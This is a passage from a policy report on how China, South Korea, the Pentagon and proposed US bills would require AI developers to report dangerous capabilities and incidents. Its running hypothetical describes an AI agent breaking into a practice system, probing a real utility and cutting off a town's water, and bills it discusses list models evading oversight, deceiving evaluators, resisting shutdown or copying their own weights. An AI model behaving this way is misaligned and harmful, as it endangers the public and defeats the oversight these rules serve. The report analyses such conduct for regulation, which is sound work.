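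The trigger would have to change, and a less well-known Pentagon clause offers a possible pattern. If a contractor on certain nuclear or homeland defence work finds that a system depends on equipment from Huawei, ZTE or another covered supplier, it must report this within three business days, even if the equipment has never caused any trouble. Within another 30 business days, it must explain how it had tried to keep such equipment out and what more it will do. An AI clause could likewise require contractors to report a dangerous capability within three days, even if it has caused no harm, and to give a fuller account a few weeks later. Under such a clause, the Pentagon would have learned of the March finding that same month.

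A clause like that would not require an act of Congress, and it could cover every model a supplier develops, including those it uses only internally. Getting developers to accept it would be harder. A developer with hundreds of millions of users has other customers, so it can refuse reporting terms more easily than a shipbuilder that depends on military orders. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models suggests that a leading developer will risk losing government business over terms it dislikes.

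The Pentagon's strongest sanction doesn't suit missed reports either. The Pentagon can exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems as a "supply chain risk", and if it withholds its reasons, the supplier cannot challenge the decision in a bid protest. But this power covers the risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and a late report is not evidence of that. And if the developer in the water utility example had never wanted to sell to the government, no contract term could have made it report the March finding.

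## China and South Korea: reporting at home and limits on sharing abroad

Chinese law requires companies to report certain security flaws to the government, even if they sell nothing to the state, and limits whom they may tell abroad. Both provisions come from a 2021 rule on vulnerabilities in "network products", meaning hardware and software. AI agents are now good at finding such flaws, so the rule covers a growing share of what AI developers discover, though it was not written for AI. South Korea's AI law has a narrower duty to report and no comparable limit on sharing abroad.

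### The 2021 rule on software flaws

According to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021), three Chinese bodies issued the rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) is the main supervisor. Duan and Xie (2021) explain that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, coordinates the work. The Ministry of Public Security also takes part.

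In China, a company that makes a product must report any security flaw in it to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Unlike the reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, this one applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw. Few companies can fix a serious flaw in two days, so the ministry will often learn of one before it is fixed.

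It is less clear who else must report. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide that still treats the deadline as current, applies it to network operators as well as makers. Independent researchers have more freedom, since an article quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* only encourages outsiders to tell the maker. But once a researcher does so, the maker has two days to tell the ministry.

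Article 9 bars anyone who finds or collects flaws from giving undisclosed ones to an overseas organisation or individual, except the product's maker. The American exemption for vulnerability disclosure is wider, because it also covers people who coordinate the repair. In China, according to the law firm Garrigues, platforms that collect flaws also generally may not publish them before a fix exists, and need government approval to publish during important events. A supplier that fails to fix or report a flaw can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000.

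Suppose the developer in the water utility example were based in Hangzhou, and its agent had broken into the practice system in March through an unknown flaw in a German company's pump-control software. The developer could tell the German company about the flaw, but it could not tell Britain's AISI, or a utility in Ohio that used the same software, until the flaw was public. If the German company supplied the software through a Chinese subsidiary, the flaw would probably have to be reported to the industry ministry within two days. The developer could still tell AISI and the utility that its agent had broken into the system, since that does not reveal the flaw.

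### The Log4j case

The best-known test of the rule came within three months and involved Log4j, free software that records events in a vast number of other programs. Volunteers maintain it at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing business of the Chinese company Alibaba, privately told Apache about a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting Log4j to record a short line of text.

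The flaw became public on 9 December, and attackers around the world began using it. The industry ministry said it had learned of the flaw that day from another security organisation. Later in December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats.

The limit on foreign sharing allowed Alibaba Cloud to tell Apache about the flaw, because Apache made the product. The ministry complained that the company had not told the ministry as well. It is debatable whether the two-day duty applied, since Alibaba Cloud used Log4j but did not make it. The company said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was.

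A report within two days would have reached the ministry by 26 November, 13 days before the public knew. Chinese officials could have used that time to protect important networks or to break into networks belonging to others. The penalty was mild, but other Chinese companies probably learned from it to report to the ministry even when the rule doesn't clearly require it.

### Whether reported flaws reach state hackers

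Microsoft argued in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more "zero-days", flaws that the maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Its evidence was mainly that the increase it saw came in the rule's first year. That timing is weak evidence on its own, because hackers can also find zero-days themselves or buy them.

In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, security researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shares reported flaws with other bodies, including some connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Lawfare, which interviewed them for a podcast, describes the rule as effectively supporting a stockpile of flaws for offensive use.

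The study makes a good case that intelligence officers can see the reports, but it does not prove that they have used any particular one. No one appears to have publicly traced an attack to a report filed under the rule. China denies sponsoring hacking, and a government has an ordinary defensive reason to want early notice of flaws. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but no general US law requires software companies to report every flaw they find to the government.

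Foreign companies have acted on the suspicion anyway. In August 2025, after hackers attacked users of its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese security firms early copies of code that demonstrates how a flaw works. Bloomberg reported that the change applied to firms in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those firms' customers may now get protection later. A similar duty for AI findings could likewise make a foreign developer hesitate to warn a Chinese rival about a jailbreak, because the rival would have to report it to the government.

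### Incident reports within one or four hours

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, set some of the shortest reporting deadlines anywhere. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major power or telecommunications networks, have one hour to report an incident, and other network operators have four hours. The text does not specify when these periods start, but they probably run from the moment the operator becomes aware of the incident, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. Operators must then submit a fuller report within 30 days of resolving the incident.

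The measures sort incidents into four levels: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. Operators must report the top three. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives a leak of more than a million citizens' personal information as an example of a reportable incident, and confirms that the duty covers foreign companies operating networks in China. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) lists criteria for the highest level, including a leak affecting over 100 million people and the complete disruption of critical infrastructure for six hours.

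The June attack in the water utility example would meet that last criterion exactly if officials had designated the town's utility as critical infrastructure. The utility would then have an hour to report it. The Chinese criterion depends on how many hours the disruption lasted, so the EU-law question of whether it was reversible would not arise.

The measures apply to operators that suffer an incident, so the developer whose agent caused the attack would probably not have to report it. An AI company must still report incidents on its own systems. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* explains that "network operator" includes companies that provide services over a network, so the term covers any developer with an online chatbot. The measures also cover harm from software defects and human error, so an agent that wiped its own developer's customer records might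 cause a reportable incident even if no hacker was involved.

A theft of model weights could also qualify, because direct economic loss is one measure of severity. But the developer would have to estimate the stolen weights' value within four hours, and if the thief had only copied them, the developer could argue that its direct loss was small.

### Safety tests before a public launch

Chinese regulators receive some AI test results before release. Interim measures on generative AI from 2023 require a company to assess the security of a public service that could influence public opinion, and to file details with the internet regulator. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set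 of questions that it should not answer.

Most of these tests check what the model writes, such as subversive, discriminatory or false statements. They would not have revealed in March that an agent could break into a water system. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a company does not have to file a model it only uses internally.

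The same measures require companies to report illegal content they find on their services. China does not appear to have a general rule requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, near misses or agents that escape their limits. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but does not create such a duty.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

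On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled technology exports. The proposal would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still treats the list as a proposal.

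The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities. Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, while four exceeded two trillion parameters. The parameter test therefore matters more than the operations test for now. The top-ten test is the hardest to predict, because the draft names no ranking body and counts measures as different as safety and how often people use a model.

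Several other entries directly affect safety work. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities among the technologies that would need a licence if they meet specified benchmarks. Some highly accurate tools for detecting AI-generated images and video would also need a licence, and others would be banned from export. The ban would also cover technology for writing malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure and adapt to avoid detection. A developer that built such a system to test its own defences could not share it with a foreign evaluator.

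China's existing rules on technology exports show what a licence could involve. A company first applies for a letter of intent, which officials have 30 working days to consider. It may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign partner until it has the letter. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days. Together, the two stages can take about nine weeks, which is far too long for an urgent warning.

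Much of what evaluators do would not need a licence. The Commerce Ministry explained that giving foreigners access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface is not an export of the model's technology. Running the model on servers abroad is an export, but a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. This distinction is clearer than the American one, which the June order on Anthropic's models left in doubt.

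The table shows what a Chinese developer could share with AISI, assuming that its model has more than two trillion parameters and that the developer has published none of the material.

| What AISI would receive | Since 16 October 2026 | If the draft takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the agent broke into the practice system | Probably no restriction | Probably no restriction |
| Access to the model over the internet | Probably no registration | No licence |
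| The model's weights | Registration first | Licence first |
| An advanced AI method for finding software flaws | Probably registration first | Licence first |
| An undisclosed flaw in another company's software | Forbidden by the 2021 rule | Still forbidden |

#### Published and open-source work

Technology already in the public domain, for instance through an open-source release or an academic paper, would be exempt. This matters a great deal in China, where leading developers often publish their models' weights. AISI could download such a model and test it without asking permission.

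The exemption is narrower for a model that is about to become public. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that open-source development would qualify for automatic licences and other measures that let exports proceed upon registration. A developer would therefore have to notify the government before publishing a large new model, but could expect quick approval. The American exclusion for published technology generally has no such step.

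#### Registration in the meantime

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way on that date. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

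ChinaTalk describes a form that covers the recipient, the technology, its end use and its level of secrecy. The form also covers exports made without a contract, possibly to capture open-source releases. The government can learn from the answers where a model is going, but not whether it is dangerous. The system seems to work quickly, at least for large companies. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state media report that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their releases within a week.

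### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a direct channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their statements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are very short and almost identical. They also announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November.

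On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 10 November he described it as a way for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

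When VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported the agreement, neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it. Neither appears to have done so since. It is also unclear whether a near miss would count as an incident. If an American AI agent probed a Chinese utility and an engineer stopped it, as in the May episode, officials in Washington might see no reason to mention it.

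The channel places no duty on companies, so each government can pass on only what it already knows, and the American government relies largely on voluntary reports. The Chinese government would hear quickly from a utility or bank attacked by an agent, but might not hear from the agent's developer. Mistrust also discourages sharing. Earlier in September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of improperly copying the abilities of American models, which China denied. A government that reports an escaped agent to its main rival also reveals something about what its companies can build.

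Even so, a fast channel could be valuable if an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power network, a situation the other reporting rules barely address. Chinese officials might mistake the attack for a deliberate act by the US government. A call within hours could prevent that, even if it included much less technical detail than a report to a regulator.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to give safety results to the government. It applies to activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, but not to AI used solely for defence or national security.

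The threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, as in California and New York. The Act's implementing decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, officials said no model in the country yet met all of these conditions.

A company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, and run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The March finding in the water utility example would belong in this submission, as would the safeguard failure in April. California's quarterly summaries cover only risks from the developer's own use of its model, but the South Korean duty covers other risks too.

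However, the Act does not require a separate report for each incident or set a deadline in hours or days for reporting one. After the June attack, the developer would have to respond through its own risk management system, but the ministry might learn of the attack only from the next set of results. By contrast, China's incident rules require a report within hours but little information about what the AI model could do beforehand.

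Foreign developers with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if they meet any one of three thresholds: total revenue of one trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in the country. The representative submits the safety results to the ministry. Under the Act, a breach by the representative counts as the developer's own. The EU's authorised representative is more independent because it must resign over a developer's breaches.

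The Act does not stop a developer from sharing the same results with AISI or another government, although South Korea's separate law on industrial technology can restrict exports of technologies the state has designated as essential. The Act also does not require the ministry to warn other countries. South Korea has its own AI Safety Institute, which works with British and American counterparts, so a finding could reach them through the institute if the ministry allowed it.

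The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), for offences such as failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order to correct a breach. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large foreign developer would probably worry more about its standing with Korean officials and customers than about the fine.

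## Proposals to widen the duty

In June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents to the federal government. His AI Incident Reporting Act could make the March finding in the water utility example reportable within a week, even if the developer had never sold anything to the government or shared anything abroad. Other members of Congress have since proposed rival bills, and the Democrats who take control in January 2027 will have to decide which, if any, to revive.

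### The Moran bill

Under the text of the U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to designate the models and developers that the duty covers. It could base the thresholds on what a model can do, so a small but dangerous model could qualify. A designated developer would then have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that any of these had occurred:

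- a model tried to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- someone stole model weights or made a credible attempt to, or a model tried to copy weights out by itself;
- a model had capabilities that could seriously help attacks on important software or infrastructure;
- a model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security or public safety;
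- a model could help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that were otherwise beyond them;
- one of these dangers nearly caused serious harm, and only luck or an outsider prevented it.

Commerce could add a seventh category by regulation. The penalty is up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a report filed 30 days late could bring penalties of up to $60 million.

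The argument for including capabilities is that it would give the government early warning. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the government needs "a reliable window" into models that could launch a cyberattack or help build a biological weapon (*Gladewater Mirror*, "Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence").

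If a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the bill would give Commerce 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. Commerce would have 30 days for other reports. Developers would also have to report the most serious cases faster than usual, by a deadline that Commerce would set.

The category for models that speed up AI research seems badly drafted because it covers only "unprompted" demonstrations. Developers routinely instruct their models to write code and run experiments, so a model that speeds up AI research usually does so because someone asked it to. The category would therefore miss most of the evidence.

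### The rival bills

The FRONTIER Act has more support in the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as his bill's only sponsor.

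The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its definition of a critical safety incident largely from California and New York, but it would count a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier proposal had allowed 15 days.

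The FRONTIER Act would not require an incident report for a dangerous capability alone, but the government could learn of the capability through an auditor. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. If a new capability invalidated the organisation's earlier favourable assessment, the organisation would have seven days to tell Commerce.

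Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July. PolicySoup's *S. 5061* (2026) shows it before the Commerce Committee. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would let companies, researchers and civil society groups voluntarily report incidents to NIST, which would publish anonymised accounts. But a developer would have to give the NSA its model, including the weights, at least 21 days before release or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

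The table applies the three bills to the water utility example, assuming that each covers the developer.

| Event | Moran bill | FRONTIER Act | Warner bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: the agent breaks into a practice system | Report within seven days, if the ability poses a serious risk | No incident report, but possibly an auditor's report | Voluntary report, if a test result counts as an "event" |
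| April: an outside evaluator gets past the safeguards | Not clearly covered | Not covered | Voluntary report |
| May: the agent probes a real utility and an engineer stops it | Report within seven days, as an attempt to gain unauthorised access | Report within 72 hours, if this is a loss of control | Voluntary report |
| June: the agent cuts off the town's water, and the developer finds out on 20 June | Report by 27 June | Report by 23 June, if this is a loss of control | Voluntary report |

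Moran's April bill covers a model that tries to get around its safeguards. Surprisingly, it does not cover the situation that led to the June order against Anthropic, in which a person got around a model's safeguards.

Another Senate proposal, a bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about advanced models before deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* finds that the bill lacks a standing system for incident reports. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published a framework instead of a bill. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require prompt reports of lost control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards, so it would probably cover both the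 March and the April findings.

### Prospects after the November elections

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The elections improved the chances of a federal reporting duty. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) lists compulsory incident reports among the leading proposals but reports no clear consensus on a final bill. Warner may chair the Intelligence Committee, and Cantwell would be the natural choice to chair Commerce. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs Commerce, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

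President Trump could still veto a bill. In September he argued that existing powers were enough, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The article also describes talks between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the Commerce Department demand proof of reasonable precautions. One version would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If that version replaced California's and New York's reporting duties with a power to ask questions, officials would have to know what to ask about to get the same information.

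### Foreign partners and contractors

None of the three bills has rules for sharing a finding with a foreign evaluator or an allied government. Moran's bill would let Commerce investigate outside the United States where the law allows. It would also let Commerce pass reports to other American agencies, but an official who wanted to warn Britain would have to rely on a general exception for preventing risks to public safety.

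The bill would still cover some events abroad, because it applies to activity "related to a covered model" without specifying who was running the model or where. For example, it would probably have required Anthropic to report what Claude Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. AISI published its account on 4 August, so Anthropic's report would have been due by 11 August at the latest.

Contractors would have to report findings themselves only in some cases. Moran's definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a designated model, so a Polish firm that retrained the agent might have to report, while a firm that only tested it would not. The FRONTIER Act would pass an auditor's duties to the auditor's subcontractors but not to the developer's contractors, much as a flow-down clause passes duties to subcontractors in defence contracts. Warner's bill treats foreign countries mainly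 as adversaries. It would set up a pilot scheme for the NSA to share intelligence about foreign threats with American AI companies that supply the government.

### Where the idea of capability reports came from

Two groups of researchers developed the idea in 2024. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues adapted the way security researchers disclose software flaws. Under their proposal, whoever finds a dangerous capability would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass it to the people able to defend against it. In the water utility example, the developer would have told the coordinator in March, and the coordinator would have warned water companies.

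*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) focuses on how to get developers to take part in reporting. In its voluntary version, developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participated in good faith. In its compulsory version, the law would protect companies from liability arising from their reports, and the government would fund staff able to understand those reports.

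Governments and companies have since adopted parts of these ideas. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because its signatories must send evaluation results to the AI Office when they release a model. Leading developers have agreed to share "capabilities of concern" with other companies, but the agreement does not cover sharing with governments. Companies and American agencies handled the encryption weaknesses of late 2026 much as O'Brien and colleagues had proposed, but no statute assigned their roles.

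No government appears to have adopted the refundable payments or a general protection from liability for AI developers. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub that would accept reports of actual harm and of dangerous capabilities, including an AI system's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons.

### Where to set the threshold

The hardest part of designing a duty like Moran's is deciding how dangerous a capability must be before a developer has to report it. Suppose ten developers each run 1,000 tests for dangerous capabilities a year, and 20 of the 10,000 results reveal something the government should act on. The table uses invented numbers to compare two possible rules.

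| Report when the model succeeds | Reports received | Important results included | Important results missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once | 2,000 | 20 | 0 |
| In at least nine attempts out of ten | 50 | 8 | 12 |

If an official takes two days to assess each report, the lower threshold requires 4,000 working days a year, or about 18 full-time specialists. An agency without them would have the important reports but might not notice them in time. The higher threshold requires 100 working days a year but misses more than half of the important findings.

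A model with a low success rate can also be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A developer could truthfully record that its model nearly always fails at a task, even though a criminal could probably complete it with an afternoon of repeated attempts.

Moran's bill covers capabilities that "could pose serious risks" to national security or public safety, without setting a numerical threshold. Read literally, this wording might include almost every new leading model, since even models less capable than Claude Fable 5 found the software flaws that alarmed officials in June. The reporting period begins when a developer learns that reportable activity "has occurred", which is easier to apply to a theft than to a capability, because a model may gain a skill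 gradually over months of training. It is also unclear whether each improved version would need a new report.

Commerce could require reports only of capabilities that no publicly available model has. That rule would have excluded Amazon's June finding, if Anthropic's later tests were right. But ten models in a row might each improve slightly on the last without any of them seeming new enough to report. Officials could reduce this problem by comparing every model with a baseline that they update only once a year.

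Another option is to require developers to report when a model crosses a risk threshold in their own safety frameworks. Developers already test against these thresholds, so they would know when to report. But the requirement would also give them a reason to set the thresholds higher.

Two-stage reporting seems the most practical answer. A developer would send a one-page notice at a low threshold, and officials would request a full report only when the notice worried them. If reading each of 2,000 notices took half an hour, and officials asked for 100 full reports, the work would take about 325 days, which two specialists could manage. The specialists would still miss some dangers that looked minor on one page, but far fewer than under the high threshold.

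### Near misses and the GovAI recommendations

Moran's bill counts an event as a near miss only if it was reasonably likely to cause serious harm and the developer's own safeguards played no part in preventing that harm. This limits the number of reports, because safeguards block many dangerous requests every day, but it also excludes useful evidence. Hoefer argues that near-miss reports can show which safeguards catch failures and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. An agency cannot learn either if it receives reports only of harms that were avoided without the safeguards' help.

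In a September 2026 brief for GovAI, a research organisation, Zaheed Kara recommends seven changes to state and EU rules, including requiring developers to report near misses. The Hugging Face breach supports that proposal, because a near-miss duty could have put OpenAI's warning signs from May on record outside the company.

Kara also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would matter most in Europe, where lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that is still being tested. It would change little in California, because SB 53 already covers models used internally.

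The proposal for independent investigations responds to the limits OpenAI placed on outside study of the Hugging Face breach. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting Commerce order a new assessment after a critical safety incident. But this would apply only to the largest developers, and the assessor could be the same organisation that had approved the developer's safety practices a few months earlier. AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents and is independent of both the airlines and their regulator.

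Kara recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. This proposal would probably cost the least and be the easiest to defend, given how long several of the 2026 incidents stayed hidden. Moran's bill would let Commerce demand records but would not require developers to create or keep them. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep audit reports for at least five years, but its reporting provisions do not mention logs of ordinary test runs.

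He also recommends better ways to identify whose agent took an action, which would help victims like Hugging Face know whom to call. He proposes a trial of safe harbours and, finally, plans to fix failures, with checks that developers carry out the plans and share the lessons with competitors.

### Safe harbours and the experience of aviation

Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a developer's report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for preventing a risk to national security or public safety and for enforcing the reporting duty.

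Suppose the developer reported the March finding but did nothing about it, and the June attack then injured people in the town. The victims could not use the report to prove that the developer knew of the danger. They could still seek the original test logs, because engineers created those for their own work. This limits the protection, although victims might not know which logs to request.

If California's attorney general learned of the March finding only from the federal report, the bill appears to prevent him from using the finding to bring a case unless he found the same facts independently. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and then sue over violations of the act's reporting rules.

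Aviation provides the best evidence on whether people report more candidly when they are protected. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington, and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

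The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the following year, because pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The protection covers only inadvertent violations, excludes crimes and accidents, and does not apply if the pilot has committed another violation in the previous five years.

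The two million reports NASA has received are good evidence that people report more freely to a body that cannot punish them. They are weaker evidence that the system prevents accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. Researchers also can't use the number of reports to measure how often something goes wrong, since people choose what to report.

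NASA's programme mainly protects individuals, whereas Moran's bill protects companies, which do not always respond to protection as individuals do. Boeing engineers discovered in 2017 that a warning light on many 737 MAX aircraft did not work as intended, the company acknowledged in 2019. Boeing decided that the fault did not affect safety and told the FAA only after a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. The missing warning did not by itself cause the crash, but the case shows how a manufacturer can keep a finding to itself by classifying it as minor. Protection from lawsuits might not have changed that judgement.

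Aviation also has a separate, stricter scheme for airlines. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and fixes the problem permanently. Similar conditions would improve Moran's bill, which gives a developer that knowingly ignored a danger the same protection as one that did not know about it.

Sen. Mark Warner's bill has the opposite weakness. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from his office, presents the bill's voluntary system as modelled on aviation, and NIST, like NASA, has no power to fine developers. The bill would keep reports from the public and preserve legal privilege, but its provisions on incident reports do not stop regulators or plaintiffs from using the reports. It therefore lacks the protection that persuaded pilots to take part.

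### Objections from both sides

Some opponents think even a duty to disclose would slow progress. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), in the free-market magazine *Reason*, objects that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could lead the government to nationalise models it considered too dangerous, which would discourage people from building better ones. That objection is much weaker against Moran's bill, which would give Commerce no power to take over or block a model. But the June order on Anthropic's models gives developers a reason to worry, because Commerce could read a report under one law and impose export controls under another. The bill's national security exception would probably allow this.

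The Frontier Model Forum objects to broad triggers on practical grounds. A developer that faces fines of $2 million a day will report anything doubtful, and its best safety engineers may spend their time writing reports instead of fixing problems. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, suggest combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Under that approach, Congress could require reports of the most serious capabilities and leave lesser anomalies to a confidential channel like NASA's.

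Others argue that reports are not enough. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, which suggests that developers may not understand what they are reporting. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wants all frontier development to stop. From their point of view, a law is inadequate if it requires a company to describe a dangerous model but then lets the company continue.

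Moran seems to accept part of this argument. He and the Democrat Ted Lieu also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises how much more the government would see under that bill than it could act on. In the water utility example, officials might learn in March that the agent could break into a control system but have no power to stop the developer from testing it again in May.
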